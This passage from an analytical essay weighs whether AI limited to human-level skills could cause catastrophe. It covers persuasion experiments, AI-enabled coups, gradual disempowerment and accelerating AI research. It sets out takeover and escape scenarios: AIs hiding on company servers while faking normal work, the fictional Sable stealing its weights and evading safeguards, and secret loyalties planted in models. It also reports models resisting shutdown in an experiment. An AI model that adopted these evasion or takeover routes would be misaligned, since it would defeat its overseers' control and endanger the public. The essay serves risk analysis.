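The forecasting prediction has held so far. It doesn't cover a machine that makes thousands of forecasts as good as the best team's. Such a machine could plan for many more possibilities than the team could, though this advantage shrinks for distant events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance for events about five years away. Metaculus tests its bots mostly on forecasts a few months ahead, so their success is little evidence of whether they could predict more distant events.

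### Experiments on persuasion

Machines have a clearer lead in persuasion experiments, although usually over ordinary people. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 participants debate topics such as school uniforms with either another person or GPT-4. Some debaters, both human and AI, knew basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without the information, it had no statistically significant lead. The human debaters were ordinary online participants with no special skill at persuasion.

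Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction in the same year. In their experiment with 1,242 Americans, people took a quiz for money while either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. People followed the AI's suggestion about 68 per cent of the time and a human's about 60 per cent. When the suggested answer was wrong, they followed the AI about 46 per cent of the time and a human about 35 per cent, so the AI was better at talking people into choices that cost them money.

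This counts against the prediction, but doesn't refute it. The people who followed bad advice thought it was good, and they had only a small bonus to lose. That is different from persuading someone to hand over their savings or betray their employer. The human persuaders also weren't trained. A fairer test would set AI against experienced salespeople or negotiators, with much more at stake. But researchers can't ethically try to ruin participants, so the best evidence on large losses may have to come from actual frauds.

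Other experiments have measured how much an AI can change political opinions and how long the change lasts. The largest, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in December 2025, involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and then discussed it with a model. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the model moved opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of the conversations remained.

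Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Knowing personal details about the listener added little, although the much smaller debate experiment had suggested otherwise. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive models worked mainly by giving people many relevant claims. People use this technique too, but few could produce so many claims in a short conversation.

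Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. If that rate continued, adding another 16 points through size alone would take ten billion times as much computing power. This suggests that persuasion won't improve rapidly just because developers make their models larger. It doesn't establish a ceiling, because better training might produce the same gain much sooner.

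Elections are a harder test, because many voters already have firm opinions. Hause Lin and colleagues had almost 6,000 people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to an AI that argued for a candidate. In the American experiment, before the 2024 election, the AI moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, it moved opposition voters by about ten points. People may tell a researcher that they have warmed to a candidate and still vote as they had planned, particularly after weeks of hearing from the other side. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American general elections. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose.

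### Persuading one person or millions

The experiments compare single conversations, but an AI no more persuasive than a good human persuader could talk to far more people. Suppose 50 canvassers each work 2,000 hours a year and hold six conversations an hour, for a total of 600,000 conversations. If one conversation in 50 changes someone's mind, they win over 12,000 people. Canvassers twice as persuasive would win over 24,000. An AI with only the original canvassers' skill that talked to ten million people would win over 200,000.

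Getting ten million people to listen is the difficult part. Researchers pay people to take part in studies, but most voters ignore campaigns if they can. In 2025 Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of getting people's attention, persuading one voter with AI conversations would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. They also thought traditional campaigning was easier to expand. A company whose chatbot people consult every day would already have their attention, and could influence them without announcing a campaign.

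A persuader can also become more skilful by testing messages on many people. If a campaign tries two messages on 500 people each, and each message works about half the time, chance alone can produce a difference of six percentage points between them. With half a million people each, that margin falls to about 0.2 points, so the campaign can detect small improvements and combine them. It doesn't have to predict how any particular person will respond, so chaos in individual brains, which Heninger and Johnson suggest might protect people from manipulation, would be little obstacle to this method.

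Rival campaigns can also use persuasive AI. If their systems are equally persuasive, much of their influence may cancel out, as seems to happen with human campaigns. Large-scale persuasion is most dangerous when one side controls the channels people rely on, or when the other side doesn't know a campaign is under way.

Some schemes need the help of only one person, such as an employee with the right password. A machine that had to persuade one particular employee might fail however skilled it was, because some people refuse whatever they are told. If any of 500 employees would do, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is more than 99 per cent. Fraudsters already approach many people in the hope that a few will respond. On average, though, about 495 of the 500 would refuse, and any of them could report the attempt.

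## Would a lead confined to human work be enough for catastrophe?

Most warnings about AI give few details of how a catastrophe would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes a lack of step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could become a threat to humanity. But at least five scenarios are detailed enough for us to list the abilities each one needs and check whether people already have them.

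The bounded assumption covers only a machine's abilities, so it bears on whether the machine could cause a catastrophe, not on whether it would try. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

### Takeover by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that machines wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. If enough copies worked together against humanity, he thinks they could kill, enslave or confine everyone. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

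Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and he uses this difference to estimate their numbers. He bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that the first such system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power that trained it could run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so about 320 million copies could each work for a year. They would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google more than a thousand to one, and equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

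Karnofsky was thinking of 2036, and companies are still far from training a model with 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025.

| | Operations to train | Operations a second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions for 2036 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| Grok 4's training, Karnofsky's running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
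| Grok 4's training, a cheaper model to run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 1.6 million |

The last row assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, so a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ operations a second. Epoch has found that the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the two lower figures would have risen about eightfold by December 2026, to between 1.3 million and 13 million copies. Training runs would reach 10³⁰ operations around the end of 2030.

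A million copies of a current model could not do the work of a million employees, since the best models still failed Epoch's test of ordinary office work. The copies also share the same weaknesses, so if one makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too. And a large workforce doesn't automatically become rich. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could earn money by trading, but 300 million traders looking for the same mispriced shares would soon run out of them.

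The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario do only what humans already do: they break into computers, make money, do research, recruit accomplices and wait for a good moment to rebel. However, nobody has ever had hundreds of millions of skilled workers with a single purpose.

Karnofsky argues that humans might not be able to stop the AIs by switching off the data centres, because the AIs would first acquire what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could safely run servers and build equipment. Human accomplices might rent the property for them. Or the AIs might stay on a company's own servers and make it look as if they were doing their normal work. He thinks a huge population of AIs could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground.

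Electricity makes this harder than he suggests. A leading AI chip of 2024 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. Even if the chips always ran at full speed, 320 million copies would need 32 million of them and 32 gigawatts of power, about as much as Britain uses on average. Better chips will reduce the figure, but probably not enough to hide the power use. Ten thousand copies would need only about a megawatt, which many ordinary data centres could supply unnoticed. So it would be hard for the AIs to be both numerous and hidden unless people had already built the data centres and trusted the AIs to run them.

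Karnofsky thinks a lead confined to human work would be enough. He expects companies to create enormous numbers of AIs because they are profitable, and to put them in charge of vehicles, robots and perhaps weapons. The AIs would mostly behave until they could win, as rebels do before a revolution. Even if people created very few AIs, he warns, a single escaped one could rent or hack computers and multiply. Both scenarios require the AIs to secure computers and equipment before anyone realises they need to be stopped.

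### Long-term plans and defenders with AI

People would also have AI to help them. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that the real contest would be between an AI with long-term goals and people using AI systems with only short-term goals. Someone can judge a short-term system's work on its merits, such as a bridge design, but a long-term system follows a strategy for years, and nobody can be sure how good the strategy is until it is complete.

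Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields, but doubt the second company would have much of an advantage, because events over long periods are so hard to predict that a cleverer planner gains little.

Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and the heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, although the company heads earned three times as much. Mayors scored only 0.6 above average. Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with long horizons depend less on the sort of intelligence that machines will have. This is weak evidence, because people also become mayors and chief executives through ambition, charm and connections, and the scores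 of those who get these jobs don't show how much better a far cleverer person would do them.

Barak and Edelman's argument about planning works best against a plot that depends on predicting a long series of events. Karnofsky's AIs don't need such a plot, because they can make money, gain access to more machines and react to whatever happens, just as a pinball player can keep correcting the ball without foreseeing its whole path. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay also pointed out that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy that people couldn't match.

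Their point about defenders is more important. A machine that could defeat the people of 2022 might lose to people who had similarly capable AI searching for intruders and repairing software. Defenders also start with nearly all the world's factories, power stations and armies, and can work openly. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly make resilience their overall approach to catastrophic risks from AI in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

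Defenders could still be at a disadvantage, however, even if their AI is as capable as the attacker's. An AI might write a software patch within minutes, but a hospital could still take months to install it. A vaccine needs trials and factories no matter how quickly someone designs it. Defenders also need AI systems that won't side with the attacker, and theirs might be copies of the attacking model.

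Karnofsky uses this last possibility to answer the objection that rival companies and governments would balance each other's power. He says that if AIs everywhere have different goals from people and cooperate with each other, it hardly matters who owns them. That is true, but it assumes a great deal. AIs trained by rival companies would have to prefer working with each other over working for their owners, and would have to arrange this without being caught. If only one company's AI turned against people, the others could help stop it.

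### An escaped AI called Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a more specific story about Sable, an AI belonging to a fictional company called Galvanic. The 80,000 Hours video *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* retells it with some changes. The accompanying notes, AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quote the book on what Sable can do at the start.

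Sable remembers what it learns, and it thinks in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve math problems. Each chip produces 100 vectors a second, for a total of more than a trillion. If each vector counts as one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think as much.

Sable is therefore superhuman from the beginning, but mainly in speed and scale. The most impressive thing it could do is prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it chooses not to because the proof would attract attention. Since the book came out, Alpöge has proved the hypothesis with the help of Claude models, at a time when the best models still couldn't meet Epoch's standard for an employee. A machine can evidently reach Sable's level in mathematics without the other skills that the story requires.

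Galvanic has about half a dozen safeguards against an escape, all tested on earlier models. The safeguard that should have raised the alarm fails because Sable's thinking has become too different from those models'. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable steals the file containing its parameters and gets 2,000 chips through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. With a hundredth of its original hardware, it can still think roughly 140 years' worth of words every 16 hours.

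At this point Sable fits the bounded assumption well. It can't safely improve itself, because more training might change its goals and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand. It has to rely on burglary, fraud and sabotage, which people already commit. It breaks back into Galvanic and replaces the parameters of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with ones that serve Sable's purposes. Galvanic then releases Sable-mini to the public.

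Later in the story, Sable builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and a global pandemic follows. The bounded assumption allows this because biomedical research is human work, but a plan that depends on new biology also depends on laboratories and on experiments that may fail. Towards the end, Sable learns to improve itself and develops technology far beyond anything people have made, which exceeds the abilities it has at the start under the bounded assumption.

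A long plan also gives people many chances to interrupt it. If a plan has eight steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, and any failure ends the attempt, the plan works 17 per cent of the time. But if the machine can fail once at each step without anyone noticing and then try again, each step succeeds 96 per cent of the time and the whole plan 72 per cent. Sable's chances therefore depend mostly on whether people detect its failures and act on them.

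AI in Context changed Sable to make it more like present models. In the video, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. The team concluded that a dangerous scenario might need only more capable versions of existing technology. Their version of Sable would also be easier to catch, because people can read its reasoning, at least as long as the words reflect what it is really doing.

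### Could machines kill everyone?

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set a higher standard in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report that The Sociable dates to May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical about AI doom, set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human being, and asked whether an AI could cause this, setting aside whether it would try.

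The team examined three routes to human extinction and rejected nuclear war. Vermeer says that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because there are so many people and they are so widely scattered.

A pandemic was more plausible, but it would still be very hard to kill everyone with one. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, an attack would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The team thought a combination of diseases could come close to that, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find some other way to kill the people in them.

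The third route was climate change. The team concluded that people would survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles, but that deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. This would require a large industrial effort that international monitors didn't discover or couldn't stop. Two of the three routes therefore remained possible, though Vermeer calls all the scenarios immensely challenging and says none could happen by accident.

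The team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, and the abilities to control the relevant physical systems, to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and to keep going after people had gone.

People already have two of those abilities. Engineers control power stations and chemical plants, and governments have hidden large projects. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Nobody has the last ability, because every human organisation depends on many other people. A data centre, for instance, needs electricity, spare parts and new chips, so it depends on the people who mine the materials, maintain the power lines and run the factories.

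A machine could do without human workers only if robots took over all their work. If a million robots could do every job in the supply chain, including making more robots, and their number doubled each year, they would take ten years to reach a billion. For most of that time, anyone could see what was happening. The danger would be greater if people had already built the robots for ordinary purposes. In a separate paper, RAND warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from becoming hostile. It added that existing safety practices for such machines could reduce the risk if manufacturers applied them properly.

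A good reply in the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* is that an AI that had already taken control of the world would be in no hurry. It could make people work for it while it built replacements, much as conquerors have put defeated populations to work. The need for human labour would then delay extinction without preventing it. But the AI would have to gain control first, and would face the same difficulties as Karnofsky's AIs. If it succeeded, that would be a catastrophe for humanity even if no one died.

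### Would a machine want power?

Even a machine with all the necessary abilities would be harmless if neither it nor anyone directing it had a reason to use them against people. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that the ability to solve problems doesn't come with a desire to dominate, and that we confuse the two because evolution gave our species both. The first story he dismissed as preposterous in his letter to Alexander was Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that uses our bodies as raw material after someone tells it to make paperclips.

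*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a fuller version of this argument. A living thing has to keep repairing and reproducing itself or it dies, so natural selection has given animals drives to find food, avoid danger and compete. A language model has no such history, and it produces answers for people and gets its goals from their instructions. Heylighen concludes that it has no motive of its own to mislead, enslave or exterminate anyone.

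He and Pinker are right that being capable doesn't make an AI want power, but many people who fear AI don't assume it does. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants only to finish a bridge design can't finish it if someone switches it off, and could finish sooner with more computers. It might therefore resist being switched off and try to acquire computers, even if it doesn't value survival or power for their own sake.

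Heylighen objects that real machines couldn't reason like this, because the consequences of an action multiply too quickly for any computer to work out which plan best serves a fixed goal. To cope with the world, a machine needs a sense of what is relevant, and he thinks language models acquire human values along with that sense when they learn from human writing. But a machine could be dangerous without finding the best possible plan, just as some people seize power without being able to calculate all the consequences of their actions. Human writing also contains plenty of ambition and cruelty for a model to learn from.

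A more technical reason for doubt, from Barak and Edelman, is that training for a short-term goal needn't produce a long-term one. Developers trained GPT-3 to predict one token at a time. If it had been maximizing its total score over a long text of its own, it could have written "blah" over and over, because after about ten repetitions the next "blah" is very easy to predict. It didn't, because training had rewarded each prediction separately.

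They also argued that training a system directly for distant goals is difficult. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a system gets through 100 actions about 37 per cent of the time, but through 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts, which leaves it hardly any successes to learn from. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because developers have since found ways to train models on much longer tasks, often by giving them credit for progress along the way.

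Experiments have produced some behaviour of the kind that instrumental convergence predicts. 80,000 Hours lists one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who found that some leading models resisted shutdown when they had tasks left to complete. The test was artificial, and resisting shutdown is far from planning to take over the world, but the result shows that a model can interfere with its off switch without having an evolved fear of death.

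We therefore can't infer what a machine is likely to do from what it could do. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists the claim that a superintelligence could destroy humanity as only the first of three explicit premises, and identifies two more that the book hardly defends. Karnofsky also sets motive aside, asking readers to suppose that AIs turn against us "for some weird reason". Someone could accept everything he says about ability and still think that AIs will never turn against us.

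### A coup that needs no followers

The motive for a catastrophe can also come from people, some of whom have always wanted power. In *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state.

Seizing a state now requires the cooperation of many other people, who may refuse. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz took Berlin with rebel troops. Civil servants wouldn't carry out the new government's orders, and the trade unions called a general strike that millions of workers joined. The coup collapsed within five days. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and that coup also failed.

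Machines that could do the work of officials, police and soldiers would remove this protection if they obeyed whoever controlled them. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government might openly replace staff with AI that obeyed only that leader. Someone at an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden after armies and ministries began using them. Or a few people might have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

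A coup like this requires only skills that people already have. Governments have administered countries, spied on their citizens and put down protests for centuries. In 1989, the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people. A country the size of the United States would need about 1.9 million to match that ratio. The computing power that trained Grok 4 could run 1.6 million copies of a fairly efficient model for a year, so a lack of computing power would hardly prevent such a force. The copies would also need to do the work well enough, but they could do that without surpassing the best human agents.

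The AIs couldn't arrest anyone by themselves, so the people behind a coup would still need armed robots and drones, or enough loyal soldiers. They would also have to put their systems in place before courts, rival politicians or other companies stopped them. Defenders with similar AI could make a great difference, because inspectors might use it to search for hidden loyalties. The defenders would have less chance if the plotters had the only good AI, or if the commander-in-chief was the one planning the coup.

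A human plot could also become a machine takeover if the AI had aims of its own, because the plotters would have given it an army. A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' work points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control it. Pinker's objection offers little reassurance against this scenario, since a human motive is enough to start the plot.

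### Losing influence without a fight

The fifth scenario doesn't require anyone to want power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilisation simply because machines became better or cheaper at nearly every job. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people influence them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't work without people.

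The second reason is that institutions have always depended on people, which is easy to overlook because we have never lived without it. In the United States, pay has accounted for about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending for roughly 70 per cent. Businesses make what ordinary people want largely because ordinary people earn money. Governments have educated their citizens and extended their rights partly because they needed capable workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology could spread only if enough of its followers survived.

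If AI did the work, all of these pressures would weaken. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep voters content. Firms that insisted on human managers would lose business to firms that didn't, and young people would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take. Companies could then spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising to keep governments from reversing the change.

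Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of income that goes to people falls from 100 to 20 per cent. People then have twice as much income as before, but they decide what happens to only a fifth of the economy. This is relative disempowerment, and it might feel like prosperity. If competition from machines also raises the price of land, energy and food fivefold, people could afford only 40 per cent as much of them as before. In the worst case, people could no longer meet their basic needs, which would be absolute disempowerment.

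In this scenario, the machines don't need to deceive anyone, cooperate with each other, escape from their owners or be far above human level. The universal worker would be more than enough, and so would a machine no better than an average employee if it cost a tenth as much.

The weak point is the assumption that people would let it happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs and influence can organise, strike, elect different governments and ban things. Jedlička thinks they may even act before the machines arrive. He compares this to a bank run, where customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Widespread fear of AI could similarly cause a political upheaval that changes how companies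 use it.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that people might notice the danger and still fail to stop it, because each country and company would fear falling behind its competitors. Jedlička's view has some historical support, since workers have won large concessions from employers and governments, but they usually did so by withdrawing work that someone needed. The strike that defeated Kapp would have had little effect if machines had been running the trains and power stations. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when people still have bargaining power, but they may not yet see much reason to use it.

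People who did no paid work could still control the economy if they owned the machines and could decide what the machines did. Some might live on their shares and others on payments from the state. If a few people owned nearly everything, most of humanity would lose its influence, but some humans would remain in charge. For humanity as a whole to lose control, the owners would also have to hand over their decisions to the machines, perhaps because they could no longer understand the businesses they owned.

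A lead confined to human work would be enough for a lasting dictatorship or a gradual loss of human influence, if people failed to stop either. It might also be enough for a takeover by machines, if people had already given them control of enough computers, factories and weapons. It would not be enough to exterminate humanity quickly, because machines would first need an industry that could run without us.

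| Scenario | Abilities needed | Do people already have them? | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by numbers | Hacking, making money, research, recruiting, organising | Yes, but not with hundreds of millions of coordinated workers | Securing computers and equipment before people react |
| Sable | The same, plus advanced biology and eventually self-improvement | Mostly, until the last part of the story | Avoiding detection at every stage |
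| Extinction | Controlling physical systems, persuading and hiding, running industry without people | All but the last | Keeping machines going without human workers |
| Coup with AI labour | Administration, surveillance and force, with complete obedience | Yes, except for the complete obedience | Putting loyal systems in place before others notice |
| Gradual loss of influence | Ordinary jobs, done better or more cheaply | Yes | People failing to resist while they still have bargaining power |

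## Would the limit last once machines do AI research?

Thousands of people already work on improving AI, so a machine far better than people at human work would also be far better at designing its successor. I. J. Good pointed this out in 1965, in the paper that defined the ultraintelligent machine. Such a machine would surpass everyone at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

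Leaving AI research off the list of the machine's skills would hardly help. AI researchers mostly write programs, do mathematics, run experiments and read each other's papers. A machine that could do all this for chemistry or finance could do it for AI as well, unless someone stopped it.

The successor might only do the same kinds of work better, which would leave the limit on breadth in place. But the AIs designing it could also aim for skills that people lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, and would be more likely to succeed than human scientists. How long the limit lasts therefore depends heavily on how fast the research goes.

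### When improvement speeds itself up

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's AI research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much.

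Researchers who study this use *r* for the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates when *r* is greater than 1, which means that each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency. To double efficiency once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers are there to do it, so the time needed changes by a factor of

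2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *r* is 1.25, the second takes 1.74 times as much work, which the larger staff finishes in a little over ten months. If *r* is 0.8, the second takes 2.38 times as much work and more than 14 months. After a few more doublings, the difference is large.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
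| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 24 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If *r* stayed at 1.25, the formula would give infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. That can't happen, because *r* must fall as the software approaches the maximum possible efficiency, but nobody knows how far away that maximum is.

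If *r* is below the threshold, progress slows but doesn't stop. With *r* at 0.8, the company still gets its thousandfold improvement in 25 years without buying any more chips. The limit could therefore fail without an intelligence explosion, although people would have much longer to notice and respond.

A thousandfold gain in efficiency doesn't produce a thousandfold gain in ability. At the rate found in the largest persuasion experiment, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add only about five points on a 100-point scale. The same increase might improve performance in mathematics far more.

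Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of the threshold. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central value of 1.2 in 2025, but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish. Such estimates require records of how much work went into a program and how much more efficient it became, and AI companies publish little of either. The estimates also describe past research by people, which may be a poor guide to what much better researchers could find.

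### Code, chips and experiments

The calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking. Any work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain, as with the universal worker's year of waiting. If researchers spend half their time writing code, producing it instantly would only double their speed. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate how much research speeds up when AI increases the amount of code a company produces, but some of his colleagues disagree with his answer.

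AI experiments need chips, and a company that suddenly had ten times as many researchers would still have the same number of chips. More efficient software eases the shortage by reducing the computation each experiment needs, and better researchers can waste fewer experiments. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so some experiments have to grow along with the best models. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers could make up for scarce chips. Researchers were a good substitute for chips in one version of their analysis, but a poor one in another version that allowed for the growing size of leading models.

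Recent training runs suggest that AI progress doesn't always require bigger data centres. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a much weaker model from 2025. But the figure covers only the training run that produced each model, not the experiments Anthropic used to learn how to train it, which may have used far more computing power.

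### How much AI research does AI do now?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from Anthropic, where a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining data on unreleased models, staffing and computing power, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

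If we call the old pace 1 and the new pace 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is a large effect for tools that still fail at ordinary office work, but it's far from the case in which AI does all the research.

The estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, where AI progress has been fastest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

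METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, along with other parts, so outsiders can't check it. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 per cent this year.

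METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models Anthropic had in July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Research might then be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the view of OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but don't yet drive a research programme. The two accounts are compatible, but Todd's forecast assumes that AI will take over the remaining work as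 steadily as it did the earlier work. The remaining work includes choosing experiments and noticing when they have gone wrong, which GPT-6 Astra failed to do in Epoch's test.

We also can't infer *r* from these figures. A company that gives its staff much better tools will speed up once, whatever the value of *r*. The first and last rows of the table differ in whether the improved models then produce a second speed-up at least as large, and a few months of data are too little to determine that.

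### Superhuman services without a superhuman agent

Drexler agrees that AI will accelerate AI research, but he doesn't think this has to produce a single machine that keeps improving itself. In the design he calls Comprehensive AI Services, separate tools carry out the different steps of research, such as proposing a method, writing the code and testing it. Their discoveries add to a stock of technology that developers can use, but they needn't make the tools themselves more powerful.

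Developers use this technology to provide services such as translating documents or designing engines. Each service has a limited task, which it may perform at a superhuman level. A translation service might need to know a great deal about medicine and law to translate well, but it would only translate. Drexler argues that once people had such services for every task, an agent that could rewrite itself would have little more to offer them.

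He also thinks human oversight needn't slow the research much. Testing a new training method inside a data centre affects the outside world far less than releasing a product, so people could let tests proceed quickly and supervise releases more closely. They could set goals and monitor results without approving each step.

This design doesn't ensure that the limit lasts, because it limits each service but not the whole collection. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can expand to any task that someone requests, including tasks no human has ever done. Drexler offers a way to keep control of abilities as they grow, without promising that they will stop growing. He accepts that people could use the services to build dangerous agents or to do harm themselves. For example, a coup that relied on AI labour would work just as well with a hundred obedient services as with one obedient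 agent.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI proposed stricter limits in November 2025. His "humanist superintelligence" would work on particular problems, mostly within one domain, with little autonomy. Medicine was one of his main examples. He cited a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed about 85 per cent of difficult published cases, compared with about 20 per cent for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the system's real lead is probably smaller, but a large lead in diagnosis seems possible.

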